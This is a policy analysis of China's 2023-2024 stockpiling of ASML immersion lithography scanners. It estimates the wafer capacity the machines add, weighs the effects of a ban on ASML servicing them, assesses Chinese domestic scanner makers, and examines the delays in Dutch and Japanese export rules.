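The jump in NXT:1980i orders fits this explanation too. The newer models were no longer available and the NXT:1980i was already restricted for some factories, so a wider ban was an obvious possibility. Some of the nearly 60 extra scanners must have been substitutes for the newer models, but only about 25 of those were lost, so substitution cannot explain the whole increase.

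The companies most at risk of restrictions also increased their purchases the most. The Select Committee examined four makers' sales to Chinese companies that were under American restrictions by February 2025. These sales more than doubled between 2022 and 2024, while the five makers' total revenue from China rose by 66%. Lam Research's sales to this group rose from $1.7 billion in 2023 to $3.7 billion in 2024, and several of the companies came under restrictions only in December 2024. This pattern fits stockpiling by buyers who expected to be cut off, but it could also have arisen without stockpiling, because American officials tend to restrict companies that are expanding quickly.

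The coming controls probably caused only part of the buying. China was carrying out a long expansion that would have required many more machines anyway, and fear of further controls led its chipmakers to buy some of them early and to choose better models than they immediately needed. This combination would explain why purchases rose so sharply in 2023 and have fallen so little since.

Order dates for each model would help most to distinguish between the explanations, especially alongside customers' requested delivery dates and the dates the machines entered production.

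| Explanation | What the records should contain |
|---|---|
| ASML was filling old orders | Orders spread over 2021 and 2022, with no jump after 7 October 2022 |
| Stockpiling before the Dutch cutoff | A jump in orders for the NXT:2050i and NXT:2100i from October 2022, and requests to bring deliveries forward to 2023 |
| Stockpiling against wider controls | More orders for the NXT:1980i after October 2023, with many machines still in storage a year after delivery |
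| Expansion of mature-chip production | Scanners ordered together with etching and deposition machines for the same factory, and in use within months |

ASML should have most of these records, because it takes the orders and its engineers install and service the scanners. Changes to requested delivery dates would be particularly useful. If a chipmaker ordered a scanner in early 2022 for delivery in 2025, and then asked in March 2023 to have it by December, the company was stockpiling, even though the order was more than a year old.

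## What the machines added to China's production capacity

The roughly 57 immersion scanners that ASML sold to China in 2023 could in principle process between 1 million and 4 million wafers of 7-nanometre chips a year. China's production of advanced chips grew by far less. Most of the scanners went to factories making other kinds of chips, and the advanced factories were short of other things, including deposition machines and memory.

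### From delivery to finished chips

A new scanner cannot make chips on the day it arrives. The factory must have a clean room ready, with power, cooling and a floor that hardly vibrates. Engineers assemble the machine, align it and connect it to the coater that applies the photoresist. They then print test patterns until it meets the resolution, overlay and speed specified in the contract.

The chipmaker also has to qualify the scanner, which means showing that it prints the company's own chips correctly. A wafer may pass through several scanners, and each one distorts the pattern slightly differently. Engineers therefore adjust a new scanner to match the ones already there, which is harder when the new one is a different model.

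A new factory has to do this for every type of machine at once. It needs etching, deposition, cleaning and inspection machines in the right proportions, because wafers pile up in front of whichever type is scarcest. When chips are faulty, engineers have to find the step that caused the fault. Less experienced teams may struggle to tell a lithography problem from one in another step, according to the AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*.

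Once production begins, a wafer typically takes two or three months to process. A scanner that reached China in late 2023 is therefore unlikely to have contributed to finished chips before mid-2024, and in a new factory it may have taken until 2025.

### Machines in use and machines in storage

The installed base is the set of machines already set up in factories. A scanner in a warehouse adds nothing to current output, but its owner can install it later.

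Shilov (2026), in *China stockpiled 343 immersion DUV tools for advanced chipmaking*, reports that China has a total of 343 immersion scanners. A pseudonymous lithography engineer, @lithos_graphein (2026), in *Lithography War*, puts the number "in operation" at about 350. If the engineer is right, hardly any of the machines are in storage, and "stockpiled" just means that China bought a lot of them.

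ASML's accounts suggest that most of the scanners delivered in 2023 did not go straight into storage. The company counts the sale of a fast-shipped machine only after the customer has accepted it, so a scanner still in its crates would appear in Chinese customs data but not in ASML's sales. The two sources agree closely for the second half of 2023, so few scanners were probably still in crates.

This evidence has gaps. ASML counts a machine as sold on delivery if it has fully tested the machine in its own factory, wherever the customer then puts it. Some sales in late 2023 were of machines that had arrived earlier, so the figures could hide a few machines that were still waiting. A customer can also accept a scanner and then leave it idle.

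Chipmakers seem more likely to have stored the machines that arrived in 2024, when equipment makers said Chinese customers were struggling to absorb their purchases. We can reasonably assume that they installed most of the 2023 scanners within a year or so. If they stored a fifth of those scanners, the capacity estimates below would fall by a fifth.

### How many scanners China has

Published counts range from 90 to 350, mainly because they cover different years.

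| Source | Number | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| ASML's unit sales and China's share of them | about 57 | Immersion scanners ASML sold to China in 2023 |
| Fedasiuk and Torres | about 90 | Immersion scanners ASML sold to China in 2024 |
| AI Futures Project | about 180 | "DUV machines" imported from 2021 to 2024, almost certainly immersion scanners only |
| Shilov | 343 | All immersion machines in China by October 2026 |
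| Shilov | 270 | ASML scanners that can make 7-nanometre chips |
| @lithos_graphein | about 350 | Immersion scanners in operation in November 2026 |

China bought about 247 DUV machines from ASML in 2024 alone. ASML sold 129 immersion scanners and 245 dry scanners worldwide that year, and China took 70% of the immersion scanners and 64% of the dry ones, according to the House Select Committee on the CCP. The AI Futures Project writes of only 180 DUV machines, though the term normally includes dry scanners.

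The figure of 180 fits well as a count of immersion scanners. Subtracting 57 for 2023 and 90 for 2024 leaves 33 for 2021 and 2022 together, which is plausible because China's share of ASML's immersion scanners was only 26% in 2022.

The total of 343 also includes about 163 machines from before 2021 and after 2024, which is fewer than one might expect. ASML's sales to China have fallen only modestly since 2024, so China may have bought well over 100 immersion scanners in 2025 and the first nine months of 2026. That would leave only a few dozen from the years before 2021. The count may leave out foreign-owned factories in China, or Chinese buyers may have spent more on other ASML machines after 2024.

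Although the 270 scanners can make 7-nanometre chips, most of them probably print mature chips or memory. The other 73 machines are presumably Nikon scanners and older ASML models with poorer overlay.

### Calculating what the scanners could produce

The number of wafers a group of scanners can support is:

wafer starts per year = scanners × wafers per hour × hours × share of time in use ÷ immersion exposures per wafer

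Wafer starts are the wafers a factory begins to process. Each wafer returns to a scanner many times, and the number of exposures is the main difference between 28-nanometre and 7-nanometre production on the same machine.

Fedasiuk and Torres put the speed of the NXT:1980i and closely related models at 275–330 wafers per hour. Tom's Hardware gives 330 for ASML's current flagship immersion scanners, so 275 is the safer figure for machines delivered in 2023. Manufacturers measure these speeds under favourable conditions, and the low case uses 200.

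Every scanner loses production time to maintenance, repairs, test wafers and late batches. The cases below assume that a scanner exposes production wafers 60% or 85% of the time.

For 7-nanometre chips, many lithography steps can use cheaper dry scanners. Fedasiuk and Torres count about a dozen critical layers that need two to four immersion exposures each, or 24–48 exposures. If another 6–12 layers need one immersion exposure each, the total is 30–60.

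A 28-nanometre chip normally needs only one exposure per layer. The cases are based on the assumption that 8–15 layers need an immersion scanner. This range is a rough guess, so the results for 28 nanometres are less certain.

| | Low case | High case |
|---|---|---|
| Scanners | 57 | 57 |
| Wafers per hour | 200 | 275 |
| Hours in a year | 8,760 | 8,760 |
| Share of time in use | 60% | 85% |
| Total exposures per year | 60 million | 117 million |
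| Immersion exposures per 28-nanometre wafer | 15 | 8 |
| **28-nanometre wafer starts per year** | **4.0 million** | **14.6 million** |
| Immersion exposures per 7-nanometre wafer | 60 | 30 |
| **7-nanometre wafer starts per year** | **1.0 million** | **3.9 million** |

The two results are alternatives, because scanner time used for 7-nanometre chips is not available for 28-nanometre chips. Each 7-nanometre wafer takes about as much scanner time as four 28-nanometre wafers.

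The 57 scanners could support 330,000 to 1.2 million wafers a month at 28 nanometres, or 83,000 to 320,000 at 7 nanometres. These figures are upper limits because they assume that a scanner never waits for any other type of machine. The low estimates are probably closer to what a real factory could achieve.

The 57 scanners include a few that arrived before the Dutch announcement of 8 March 2023. Only about 7% of ASML's sales to China that year came in the first quarter, so leaving these machines out would barely change the results.

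### Checking the American Enterprise Institute's estimate

Fedasiuk and Torres made a similar calculation for 2024. They multiplied the 129 immersion scanners that ASML sold worldwide by China's 70% share and got about 90. They estimated that these machines could support "several million" wafer starts a year for 7-nanometre-class chips.

The figure of 90 scanners is sound because the 70% used to calculate it is a share of units, according to the Select Committee, which obtained the percentage from company data. Fedasiuk and Torres took the same percentage from an article by CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, and describe it as a share of sales, which could mean revenue. A share of revenue would be the wrong figure to apply to a number of machines, because Chinese buyers may choose cheaper or more expensive models than other customers do.

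Fedasiuk and Torres's estimate of each scanner's capacity is too high. Their "theoretical ceiling" of 2.4 million exposures a year is 275 wafers per hour multiplied by all 8,760 hours in the year, which leaves no time for maintenance, repairs or waiting. Under the low and high assumptions above, a scanner makes between 1.1 million and 2.0 million exposures a year.

At 30–60 exposures per wafer, 90 scanners running without stopping could support 3.6–7.2 million wafer starts a year. Realistic stops and speeds lower the range to 1.6–6.1 million, and even the low end is a large number of advanced wafers.

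The greater problem is that the calculation assumes all 90 scanners would make 7-nanometre chips. Chinese companies also bought them for mature logic chips and memory, and a factory could use them all for 7-nanometre chips only if it had everything else those chips require. Fedasiuk and Torres partly acknowledge this, describing memory and packaging as separate obstacles for China and estimating its current output at only 1–2% of the US-led chip industry's capacity.

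### What China actually produced

The Select Committee found "limited expansion" in China's revenue and wafer capacity for advanced logic chips since the United States imposed restrictions on SMIC in 2020 and on advanced equipment for all of China in 2022. Chinese companies hold a low single-digit percentage of the world market for advanced logic chips and a mid-to-high single-digit one for memory.

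Production of older chips has grown faster, and China's share of world capacity is rising. The committee attributes this to the lack of restrictions on equipment for making these chips.

AI chip output is another check on the advanced figures. The Select Committee cites a US government assessment that Huawei would make no more than 200,000 Ascend AI chips in China in 2025. Press reports put the number at the equivalent of 250,000 Ascend 910Cs, Huawei's most powerful model. One independent analysis projected 800,000, but Fedasiuk and Torres explain that most of these came from wafers TSMC had made before US sanctions took effect. American companies were expected to deploy more than 14 million AI chips in the United States that year, many of them considerably more powerful than Huawei's.

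It takes surprisingly little scanner time to print AI chips in these numbers. The relevant formula is:

working dies = wafer starts × dies per wafer × yield

A die is a single piece of silicon cut from a wafer, and yield is the share of dies that work. About 60–80 large AI dies fit on a wafer. Fedasiuk and Torres give Huawei's target for 2026 as 1.6 million logic dies and cite yields as low as 20% for SMIC's 5-nanometre process. That yield can serve as a pessimistic figure for 7 nanometres, and 50% as a more optimistic one.

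With these numbers, Huawei would need 40,000 to 133,000 wafers a year. By the earlier formula, one scanner can support 17,500 to 68,000 wafers of 7-nanometre chips a year. Even with the most pessimistic figures, eight scanners would be enough. A real production line would need some spare machines, and SMIC also makes advanced chips for phones. But China had 270 suitable scanners by late 2026, so a national shortage of scanners cannot be what is holding back its AI chips.

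### What else limits advanced output

One reason is that advanced factories own only some of the scanners. According to the Select Committee, four of the five leading equipment makers earned 45% of their Chinese revenue between 2022 and 2024 from companies that were under US restrictions by February 2025, and the rest from other companies. The restricted group also includes memory makers and all of SMIC, which makes mature chips as well as advanced ones.

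In 2024, ASML received $2.98 billion, roughly a quarter of its Chinese revenue, from Chinese companies that were already restricted at the time of the sale. The three American makers together received $786 million from such companies. The committee does not divide ASML's figure between advanced and mature production lines.

#### Etching and deposition machines

Because multipatterning adds deposition and etching steps, a 7-nanometre line without EUV scanners needs an unusually large number of these machines.

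Deposition and other machines seem to have limited SMIC's output more than scanners did. Zafar reports in *China's Huawei Can Make ~750,000 Advanced AI Chips Despite US Sanctions* that, according to industry sources who spoke to CSIS, SMIC overcame a key bottleneck in expanding its 7-nanometre production by acquiring American deposition and other machines. If SMIC had been short of scanners, deposition machines would have done little to raise its output.

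SMIC could buy some American equipment legally. When the United States restricted the company in 2020, it applied a presumption of denial only to licences for machines "uniquely required" to make chips at 10 nanometres and below. One equipment maker applied for 196 licences to supply SMIC or a restricted affiliate between January 2021 and December 2024. American officials approved 110 and denied 22, and the other 64 were pending or had been sent back without a decision. Another maker received 39 approvals from 66 applications over a similar period.

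The Select Committee thinks these approvals were very unlikely to cover advanced equipment. But many etching and deposition machines can, like scanners, be used to make both mature and advanced chips, so equipment licensed for a mature production line may still have helped an advanced one.

China as a whole does not appear to have been short of equipment other than lithography machines. Nikkei's *Can China build its own ASML?* puts lithography at nearly a quarter of world spending on chipmaking equipment. At that ratio, the $8.75 billion that China spent on imported lithography machines in 2023 would go with about $26 billion of other equipment. China imported about $19 billion of other machines for processing wafers and $4 billion of inspection equipment. Chinese manufacturers, with 14% of their home market, would have supplied roughly another $5 billion, bringing the total to about $28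 billion.

This comparison is of little use for assessing advanced factories, because a country can have enough etching machines overall and still lack the few types that a 7-nanometre process depends on. The American and Japanese rules targeted those types.

#### Yield and memory

Low yield reduces output. If 20% of dies work, a factory needs two and a half times as many wafers to make the same number of chips as it would at 50%, and each wafer takes up time on all the other machines. Yield normally improves with practice, but the AI Futures Project reports that SMIC has not yet reached a viable yield at 5 nanometres, which leaves 7 nanometres as its most advanced generation in large-scale production.

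AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacks of memory chips placed next to the processor. The Select Committee cited a forecast that Huawei's output of the Ascend 910C would fall to about 300,000 in 2026 if China could not make more of this memory. Each 910C contains two logic dies, so Huawei would use only about 600,000 of the 1.6 million dies it was aiming for. Extra scanners at SMIC would not ease the memory shortage, but they might at CXMT, which leads China's effort to make high-bandwidth memory.

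### Moving machines between factories

China may be able to expand its advanced production without buying more immersion scanners, because its other factories have many more of the models its advanced factories use. The AI Futures Project argues that China cannot produce more 7-nanometre chips unless it imports more of these scanners or learns to build its own. That would be true if the advanced factories could use only the machines they already have.

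A company can transfer a scanner to another factory, and corporate links make this easier. The Select Committee found that a single Shenzhen state-owned company owns three chipmakers, SwaySure, PST and PXW. The committee places all three in Huawei's network, and PXW's factory is close to the network's newer ones. The United States restricted PXW in December 2022 but did not restrict SwaySure and PST until December 2024. During those two years, SwaySure and PST could buy American equipment that PXW could get only with a licence. CXMT has a similar relationship with CXJD, an unrestricted company with the same ultimate owner.

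These links show that transfers would be easy to organise, and the committee warns that Chinese companies can divert machines in this way. The links are not evidence that anyone has moved a particular scanner. Moving one would be expensive, because engineers would have to take it apart, reassemble it and qualify it again. A factory next door could instead send over wafers for the layers it cannot print itself.

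The simplest option is for a factory to change what it makes. SMIC's Beijing company was among the largest customers of all five leading equipment makers between 2022 and 2024. SMIC is now expanding its Beijing plants to make 14- and 7-nanometre chips, according to Nikkei. Scanners that SMIC bought for mature chips at those plants would not have to be moved.

The main drawback of using the scanners to make more advanced chips is lost mature production. One 7-nanometre wafer takes the scanner time of about four 28-nanometre wafers, so if the scanners were fully occupied, making another 100,000 advanced wafers a year would mean making about 400,000 fewer mature ones. The drawback would be smaller if demand for mature chips were weak or some scanners were idle. A large stock of scanners therefore gives China the option of expanding advanced production later, once it has solved its problems with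 yield, memory and other equipment.

### How much capacity came from the notice period

ASML sold China 57 immersion scanners in 2023, about 17% of the 343 in the country by October 2026. The notice period added far fewer than 57, because China would have bought many of them anyway.

| Scanners counted | Number | Share of the 343 |
|---|---|---|
| All immersion scanners sold to China in 2023 | 57 | 17% |
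| Those bought because of expected controls | 19–29 | 6–8% |
| Restricted models only | 7–25 | 2–7% |

The middle row applies the earlier estimate that expected controls caused a third to a half of China's purchases from ASML in 2023, so it includes purchases prompted by the American rule as well as the Dutch announcement. It also includes older models that most Chinese factories could still buy in 2024. Buying one of these in 2023 gave a factory the capacity a year or two sooner, but the factory did not necessarily end up with more scanners.

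The restricted models are a better measure of the lasting effect. If the Dutch rule had taken effect the day it was announced, it could have stopped nearly all the NXT:2000i, NXT:2050i and NXT:2100i scanners that reached China in 2023. The lowest of the earlier estimates is 7–12 scanners, and the highest is about 25. That many scanners could support between 120,000 and 1.7 million wafer starts a year at 7 nanometres.

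Even this overstates what China gained, because some buyers would have ordered an NXT:1980i instead, as they did in 2024. The notice period permanently added probably no more than about 5% to China's stock of immersion scanners. Leaving the older models out of the rule added several times as much.

The effect on advanced chips could be larger than 5%, because the restricted scanners are the most accurate. The Select Committee reports that they can make chips at 5 nanometres and in some cases 3 nanometres, though probably with low yields. A factory would benefit most from their better overlay on its critical layers. If most of them went to SMIC's advanced lines, even 7–12 scanners could handle all the immersion exposures for Huawei's 2026 target. But SMIC was already making 7-nanometre chips in 2022, so it could have made many of the same chips on older scanners, with more waste.

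## How long the machines stay useful without foreign parts and service

The scanners China bought in 2023 need regular maintenance to keep producing chips. ASML still does much of this work in Chinese factories, with the Dutch government's permission. The MATCH Act, a bill before the US Congress, is meant to stop it. If the machines depend on ASML as heavily as the bill's supporters believe, governments could take away part of what China gained by stockpiling, even years after the machines arrived, by ending this service.

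### What wears out

An immersion scanner gets its light from a laser that fires electrical pulses through a gas mixture. The pulses wear out the chamber that holds the gas, and the ultraviolet light gradually damages the optics. Cymer (2017), an ASML subsidiary in California that makes these lasers, said its earlier models needed servicing every 30 billion pulses, or every seven to eight months in a busy factory. A redesigned chamber extended the interval to 40 billion pulses, or about ten months. A model Cymer launched three years later can run for a year between scheduled services, according to *Argon Fluoride Light Source* (2020).

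The gas needs replacing much more often. On an older series of Cymer lasers, one filling lasted up to 2 billion pulses, according to Silicon Semiconductor. At the rate above, that is about two weeks.

The rest of the scanner needs regular calibration, software updates and component repairs, according to TrendForce's *USMCA enters annual review*. Fedasiuk and Torres estimate that DUV machines need specialised maintenance about every six months.

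Parts also fail between services. A stopped machine can cost a factory thousands of euros per minute, according to ASML's *Customer support*, and ASML keeps spare parts near its customers so that it can meet more than 99% of requests within 24 hours. A factory without this supply would lose output well before its scanners failed permanently. If longer waits for parts cut the share of time that scanners are in use from 85% to 60%, the two cases in the capacity estimates above, output would fall by almost 30%.

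### Who maintains the scanners in China

ASML has about 10,000 customer support employees worldwide and stations some of them permanently at chip factories. Most of its support engineers in China are Chinese. ASML and Tokyo Electron hire engineers there locally, often through subcontractors, and send in foreign specialists only for certain jobs, according to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*. The Beijing support job in ASML's advertisement *UIR Associate Engineer* is open to people with less than a year's experience. The advertisement describes the support team's work as installing, repairing and maintaining machines, and passing know-how to the customer.

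ASML has been expanding its repair and service work in China. In 2025 it planned a new repair centre in Beijing to replace an older one (Feng, *ASML to build reuse-and-repair centre in Beijing despite US-China tech tensions*). In 2026 it planned to hire about 300 people in China, including service and installation engineers (Liu, 2026, *ASML to Add 300 Staff in China This Year*).

### Repairs and upgrades

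ASML needs a Dutch licence to supply spare parts and software updates for restricted scanners, even those it sold before the restrictions. The Dutch foreign ministry confirmed this in AJOT's *ASML needs licence to service some equipment in China, Dutch government says* (2024), and said the requirement also covered the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i. The requirement does not cover every part. According to Tom's Hardware's *ASML under fire for selling DUV equipment to Chinese firm*, the ministry considers only some parts strategically important, even though a scanner needs all of them to work.

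In 2024 Evertiq reported that the Dutch government would probably restrict servicing when the existing licences expired at the end of that year, and that the affected machines would stop working from 2025. This did not happen, and *US bill targets ASML's immersion business in China with expanded export curbs* (van Gerven, 2026) reports that the government was still allowing ASML to service machines in China in April 2026.

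ASML is allowed to keep a scanner running but not to improve its overlay or speed by more than 1%, according to Fudzilla's *China upgrades ASML kit to get around US controls* (2025), which summarises a Financial Times investigation. For a scanner that processes 275 wafers an hour, a 1% gain in speed is fewer than three extra wafers an hour.

Multipatterning leaves little room for overlay errors. Suppose a factory makes wires that repeat every 40 nanometres, as in TSMC's 7-nanometre process, by printing every second wire in one exposure and the rest in another. If each wire is 20 nanometres wide, the gaps are 20 nanometres too.

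| Error between the two exposures | Narrower gap | Wider gap |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20 nm | 20 nm |
| 1.5 nm (limit in the Dutch rule of 2023) | 18.5 nm | 21.5 nm |
| 2.4 nm (limit in the Dutch extension of 2024) | 17.6 nm | 22.4 nm |
| 5 nm (invented figure for a badly worn machine) | 15 nm | 25 nm |

When a chip's wires are closer together, a small defect is more likely to join two of them and ruin the chip. A scanner that loses accuracy may therefore become useless for 7-nanometre chips but still be able to make less advanced ones.

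Chinese factories have improved their scanners without ASML's help. Fudzilla reports that they bought better lenses, sensors and wafer stages (the tables that move wafers under the lens) on the second-hand market and had outside engineers install them. Some of the parts came from scanners dismantled abroad, according to the Tom's Hardware article *Chinese fabs are reportedly upgrading older ASML DUV lithography chipmaking machines*. ASML said it does not support upgrades beyond what the law permits.

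A rule that allows repairs but forbids upgrades is hard to enforce. A new wafer stage may restore an old scanner's lost accuracy or make the scanner more accurate than it ever was, and the same engineer can do either job. ASML has to respect the 1% limit, but an independent engineer with second-hand parts is much harder to supervise.

### How output would fall without parts

An invented example shows how quickly a country could lose its scanners. It has 100, and foreign companies stop supplying parts and service. Each year, 30% of the working scanners fail because they need a part that nobody can supply. Engineers can dismantle some of the failed machines and use their good parts to repair others. If each dismantled scanner provides enough parts to repair two, then of the 30 that fail in the first year, engineers take apart 10 and repair 20. The country loses 10 scanners instead of 30. In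 general:

working scanners after t years = starting number × (1 − f ÷ (r + 1))ᵗ

Here f is the share that fails each year and r is the number of scanners that engineers can repair with parts from one dismantled machine. The last column of the table assumes that the factories also stored enough parts to prevent any losses for two years.

| Years after the cutoff | No spare parts | Parts from dismantled scanners | Two years of stored parts, then dismantling |
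|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 70 | 90 | 100 |
| 2 | 49 | 81 | 100 |
| 3 | 34 | 73 | 90 |
| 5 | 17 | 59 | 73 |

Taking parts from broken machines to repair others works only if the machines fail for different reasons. If 30 scanners stop because their laser chambers have worn out, none can supply a working chamber for the others, and factories would need stored chambers or a new supplier.

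Taking out a scanner's wafer stage without factory calibration can ruin the machine's alignment, according to a Chinese columnist quoted by Asia Times. Chinese engineers reportedly damaged an older ASML machine when they took it apart to study it, according to TrendForce.

Scanners still in storage would be a better source of parts, because each contains an unused laser, lens and wafer stage. The memory makers CXMT and YMTC have reportedly stockpiled enough ASML machines for three years of expansion, according to TNW's *China’s answer to ASML runs on Zeiss lenses, Financial Times reports*.

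A shortage of parts might reduce China's output of mature chips and memory long before it affected AI chips, because China could reserve its working scanners for advanced chips. Even with no spare parts, 17% of its 343 immersion scanners, or about 58, would still work after five years. Meeting Huawei's 2026 target for AI chips would take about eight scanners, on the pessimistic figures used earlier. Protecting AI chips this way depends on the surviving scanners staying accurate enough for multipatterning and on Chinese companies sharing their parts, which competitors may not want to do unless the government makes them.

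### The dispute over a service ban

Fedasiuk and Torres want the United States and its allies to stop ASML from servicing any scanner in China that can make near-frontier chips. Otherwise, they argue, China could keep its scanners running indefinitely, which would undermine every restriction on new sales. McGuire (2025) made a similar case to the House Foreign Affairs Committee and added that the current arrangement shifts business away from American companies. The United States already bars its own equipment makers from servicing advanced Chinese factories. Applied Materials expected the ban to cost it $400 million in revenue in its 2025 financial year, according to TrendForce.

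Some experts told ChinaTalk that the affected machines would all stop working within a year. A laser runs for about a year between services, so this could happen if a factory had no spare chambers and no other supplier, but neither condition seems likely.

Chinese factories have had time to prepare since members of Congress introduced the MATCH Act in April 2026. They have even more reason to buy spare parts early than scanners, because parts are smaller, cheaper and easier to store, and a factory that lacks one laser chamber loses the output of a machine worth tens of millions of euros. Chinese factories are already using independent engineers and unofficial parts to keep older ASML machines running, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*.

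ChinaTalk expects parts to be a bigger problem for China than labour, since ASML's Chinese engineers could work for the factories directly if the company left. Most replacement lasers come from Cymer or its Japanese competitor Gigaphoton, and it is unclear from the bill whether they could still supply Chinese factories. If Gigaphoton could, a ban on ASML's engineers would achieve much less. A Chinese company, RSLaser, might also be able to supply some replacements.

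Fouquet, ASML's chief executive, argues that a ban would force China to build its own maintenance network and would permanently end foreign influence over the machines, according to Huxiu's *美方欲切断在华DUV维保，荷兰：美国不是ASML的老板* (2026). Dassen, the finance chief, said the bill would also speed up China's development of competing machines, Zhang reported. ASML has an obvious interest in making these arguments, since Bank of America estimates that a full ban on immersion sales and service in China would cut the company's revenue by 14–15%.

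@lithos_graphein, the pseudonymous lithography engineer, opposes a ban for a different reason. Once ASML left, a Chinese toolmaker could take over servicing of about 350 scanners, study them part by part and collect the data they produce while running. The engineer says that even the factories cannot see this data today, and that ASML relies on it to improve its designs.

The objection is serious, but the danger is probably not immediate. Chinese companies already own the scanners and have taken at least one apart, but this has not enabled them to build one as good. Data from working machines would be more useful, but a Chinese toolmaker would still need lenses and lasers of the same quality. China could plausibly learn a great deal over ten years, but in the first two or three it would probably lose more from poor maintenance than it gained from better designs.

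A ban would also make it harder to see how Chinese factories use their scanners. The Bureau of Industry and Security has treated having manufacturers' staff on site as a safeguard against unauthorised transfers. Without ASML's engineers, outsiders would be less likely to notice if a factory moved a scanner from a mature production line to an advanced one. The safeguard has limits, though, since the independent upgrades took place while ASML was still servicing machines in China.

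A service ban would probably reduce China's output gradually over several years. Output would fall faster if Japan joined the ban and if Chinese factories had little warning, but Washington has already given them at least eight months' warning.

### Chinese replacements

China started making its own immersion scanners in 2026. They are made by Shanghai Aishengna Electronic Technology Group, a state-owned company founded in 2023, according to The Straits Times' *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026). The company planned to make about five scanners in 2026 and about 20 in 2027. ASML shipped 131 immersion scanners in 2025, as Sterling notes in *China's chip tool push shows ASML caught in US-China squeeze*.

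By the end of July, Aishengna had delivered its first five DUV machines, and chipmakers were testing them in their factories, according to DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026). TNW reports that Yuliangsheng, a Shanghai company, expected to build 12 DUV machines by the end of the year. The two figures may overlap, because some reports say that Aishengna has absorbed Yuliangsheng's engineers. Yuliangsheng's 12 may also include dry scanners.

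The new Chinese scanners are designed for 28-nanometre chips, and SMIC has tested a Yuliangsheng machine with multipatterning to make 7-nanometre chips. The Financial Times compared that machine to ASML's NXT:1950i, which came out in 2008. Neither SMIC nor Yuliangsheng has published speed or overlay figures, so it is impossible to say how many ASML scanners the Chinese machines could replace. JPMorgan's analysts pointed out that a chipmaker needs a scanner to stay accurate and reliable over thousands of wafer runs, which a handful of new machines cannot yet demonstrate.

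Earlier announcements are a reason for caution. Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE), China's established scanner maker, announced a 28-nanometre immersion machine in 2023, but no factory has put it into use, whereas Aishengna has machines in customers' factories. CSIS's *Breakthroughs or Boasts?* notes that Chinese companies and local governments have strong incentives to exaggerate their progress.

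Forecasts for a competitive Chinese scanner differ by years. @lithos_graphein mentions estimates that China will match the restricted immersion models by 2030, but considers them far too optimistic. James (2026), in *Shanghai Aishengna named as the maker of China's first domestic immersion DUV*, puts the first viable Chinese scanner that can make 7-nanometre chips in 2038. That date seems very cautious given SMIC's tests, unless "viable" means about as productive as ASML's machines.

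The Chinese scanners also depend on foreign suppliers. Many critical components come from Japan, and Tom's Hardware reports that supplier delays have limited production in 2026 to about five machines.

| What a scanner needs | Main foreign source | Chinese alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Projection lens | Zeiss of Germany, whose lenses Yuliangsheng reportedly uses | Fujian Zhiqi Photonics, with funding from Huawei, is working on one |
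| Laser | Gigaphoton of Japan and Cymer of the United States | RSLaser has supplied lasers for SMEE's older machines |
| Other critical components | Mostly Japan | Not yet available in sufficient numbers |
| Photoresist for immersion scanners | Mostly Japan | Chinese suppliers have under 1% of the market |

Zeiss says it sells lithography lenses only to ASML, and TNW reports that Yuliangsheng could have bought them second-hand in China. Second-hand lenses may be enough for a dozen machines, but they are an unreliable supply for regular production.

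If China lost 10% of its scanners a year, as in the example with dismantling, it would lose about 34 in the first year. Aishengna plans to make 20 in 2027, which would replace fewer than two-thirds of them, and less than a third of their capacity if each domestic scanner did half the work of an ASML machine. The domestic scanners could still help advanced production indirectly, by taking over other work and freeing ASML scanners for 7-nanometre production. HotHardware's *China's New DUV Lithography Machines Mark A Major Shift* suggests that they may be good enough for memory and simpler supporting chips.

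## Why the delays arose and how a coalition could shorten them

ASML kept delivering its best immersion scanners to China for 451 days after the first US equipment rule took effect. Diplomacy and drafting took up part of that time. The Dutch government chose to allow most of the remaining delay, and later showed that it could act within a day.

### Where the time went

The United States adopted export controls in October 2022 without binding commitments from the Netherlands or Japan, and those controls gave Chinese buyers their first warning. According to ChinaTalk, Washington usually adopts stricter controls first and gives the two allies time to follow. The January 2023 deal was informal, and no government published a deadline for action.

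| Stage | Netherlands | Japan |
|---|---|---|
| From the US rule to the country's own announcement | 152 days | 175 days |
| Public comment on the draft | – | 29 days |
| Preparing the final text | 114 days | 24 days |
| From publication to effect | 63 days | 61 days |
| Further deliveries under temporary licences | 122 days | – |
| Total | 451 days | 289 days |

If Washington had waited for its allies and held back its own rule until March 2023, China's advanced factories could have bought American machines for another five months.

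### Delay required by law and delay by choice

The U.S. Bureau of Industry and Security can release an export rule and enforce it the same day. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts these rules from the normal procedure for federal regulations, which includes a round of public comments and a 30-day wait before a rule takes effect.

Dutch law is nearly as flexible. In September 2024 the trade minister extended the 2023 rule to older scanners, and the change took effect one day after publication. The law is therefore very unlikely to have required the 63-day wait for the original rule. EU law lets member states add national controls for public security as long as they notify the European Commission, so it was not the obstacle either.

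The government also chose to allow the 122 days of licensed deliveries, so that ASML could fulfil contracts it had signed. Together with the 63 days, that makes 185 days of avoidable delay. The 114 days of drafting are harder to classify, because officials needed time to write precise technical limits but could have done this before they announced anything.

Japan had less freedom than the Netherlands to shorten the delay. Its Administrative Procedure Act normally requires ministries to accept comments on a draft for at least 30 days, and the trade ministry allowed exactly 30, counting both the first and last day. It did not use the act's exception for urgent cases. The two months between publication and effect look more like a courtesy to exporters than a legal requirement, but they were useful because about ten companies had to check their products against 23 technical descriptions, whereas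 ASML only had to recognise three of its own models.

### What faster controls would have stopped in 2023

China received an estimated 7–25 restricted Dutch scanners in 2023. Only ASML knows in which months they arrived, so in the next table we assume that their arrivals were spread over the year in the same way as ASML's total sales to China.

| Option | Restricted scanners stopped in 2023 | Main cost |
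|---|---|---|
| US foreign direct product rule from October 2022 | 7–25 | Conflict with the Netherlands and Japan |
| Dutch rule in force on the day of the announcement, 8 March | 7–24 | Allies must agree and draft in secret |
| Interim licence requirement from 8 March | 7–24 | Delays for buyers who would later get a licence |
| Rule in force on publication, 30 June | 5–18 | Exporters have no time to prepare |
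| Rule in force on 1 September, without temporary licences | 3–12 | Broken contracts |
| Voluntary halt in late 2023 | A handful | ASML carries the legal risk |

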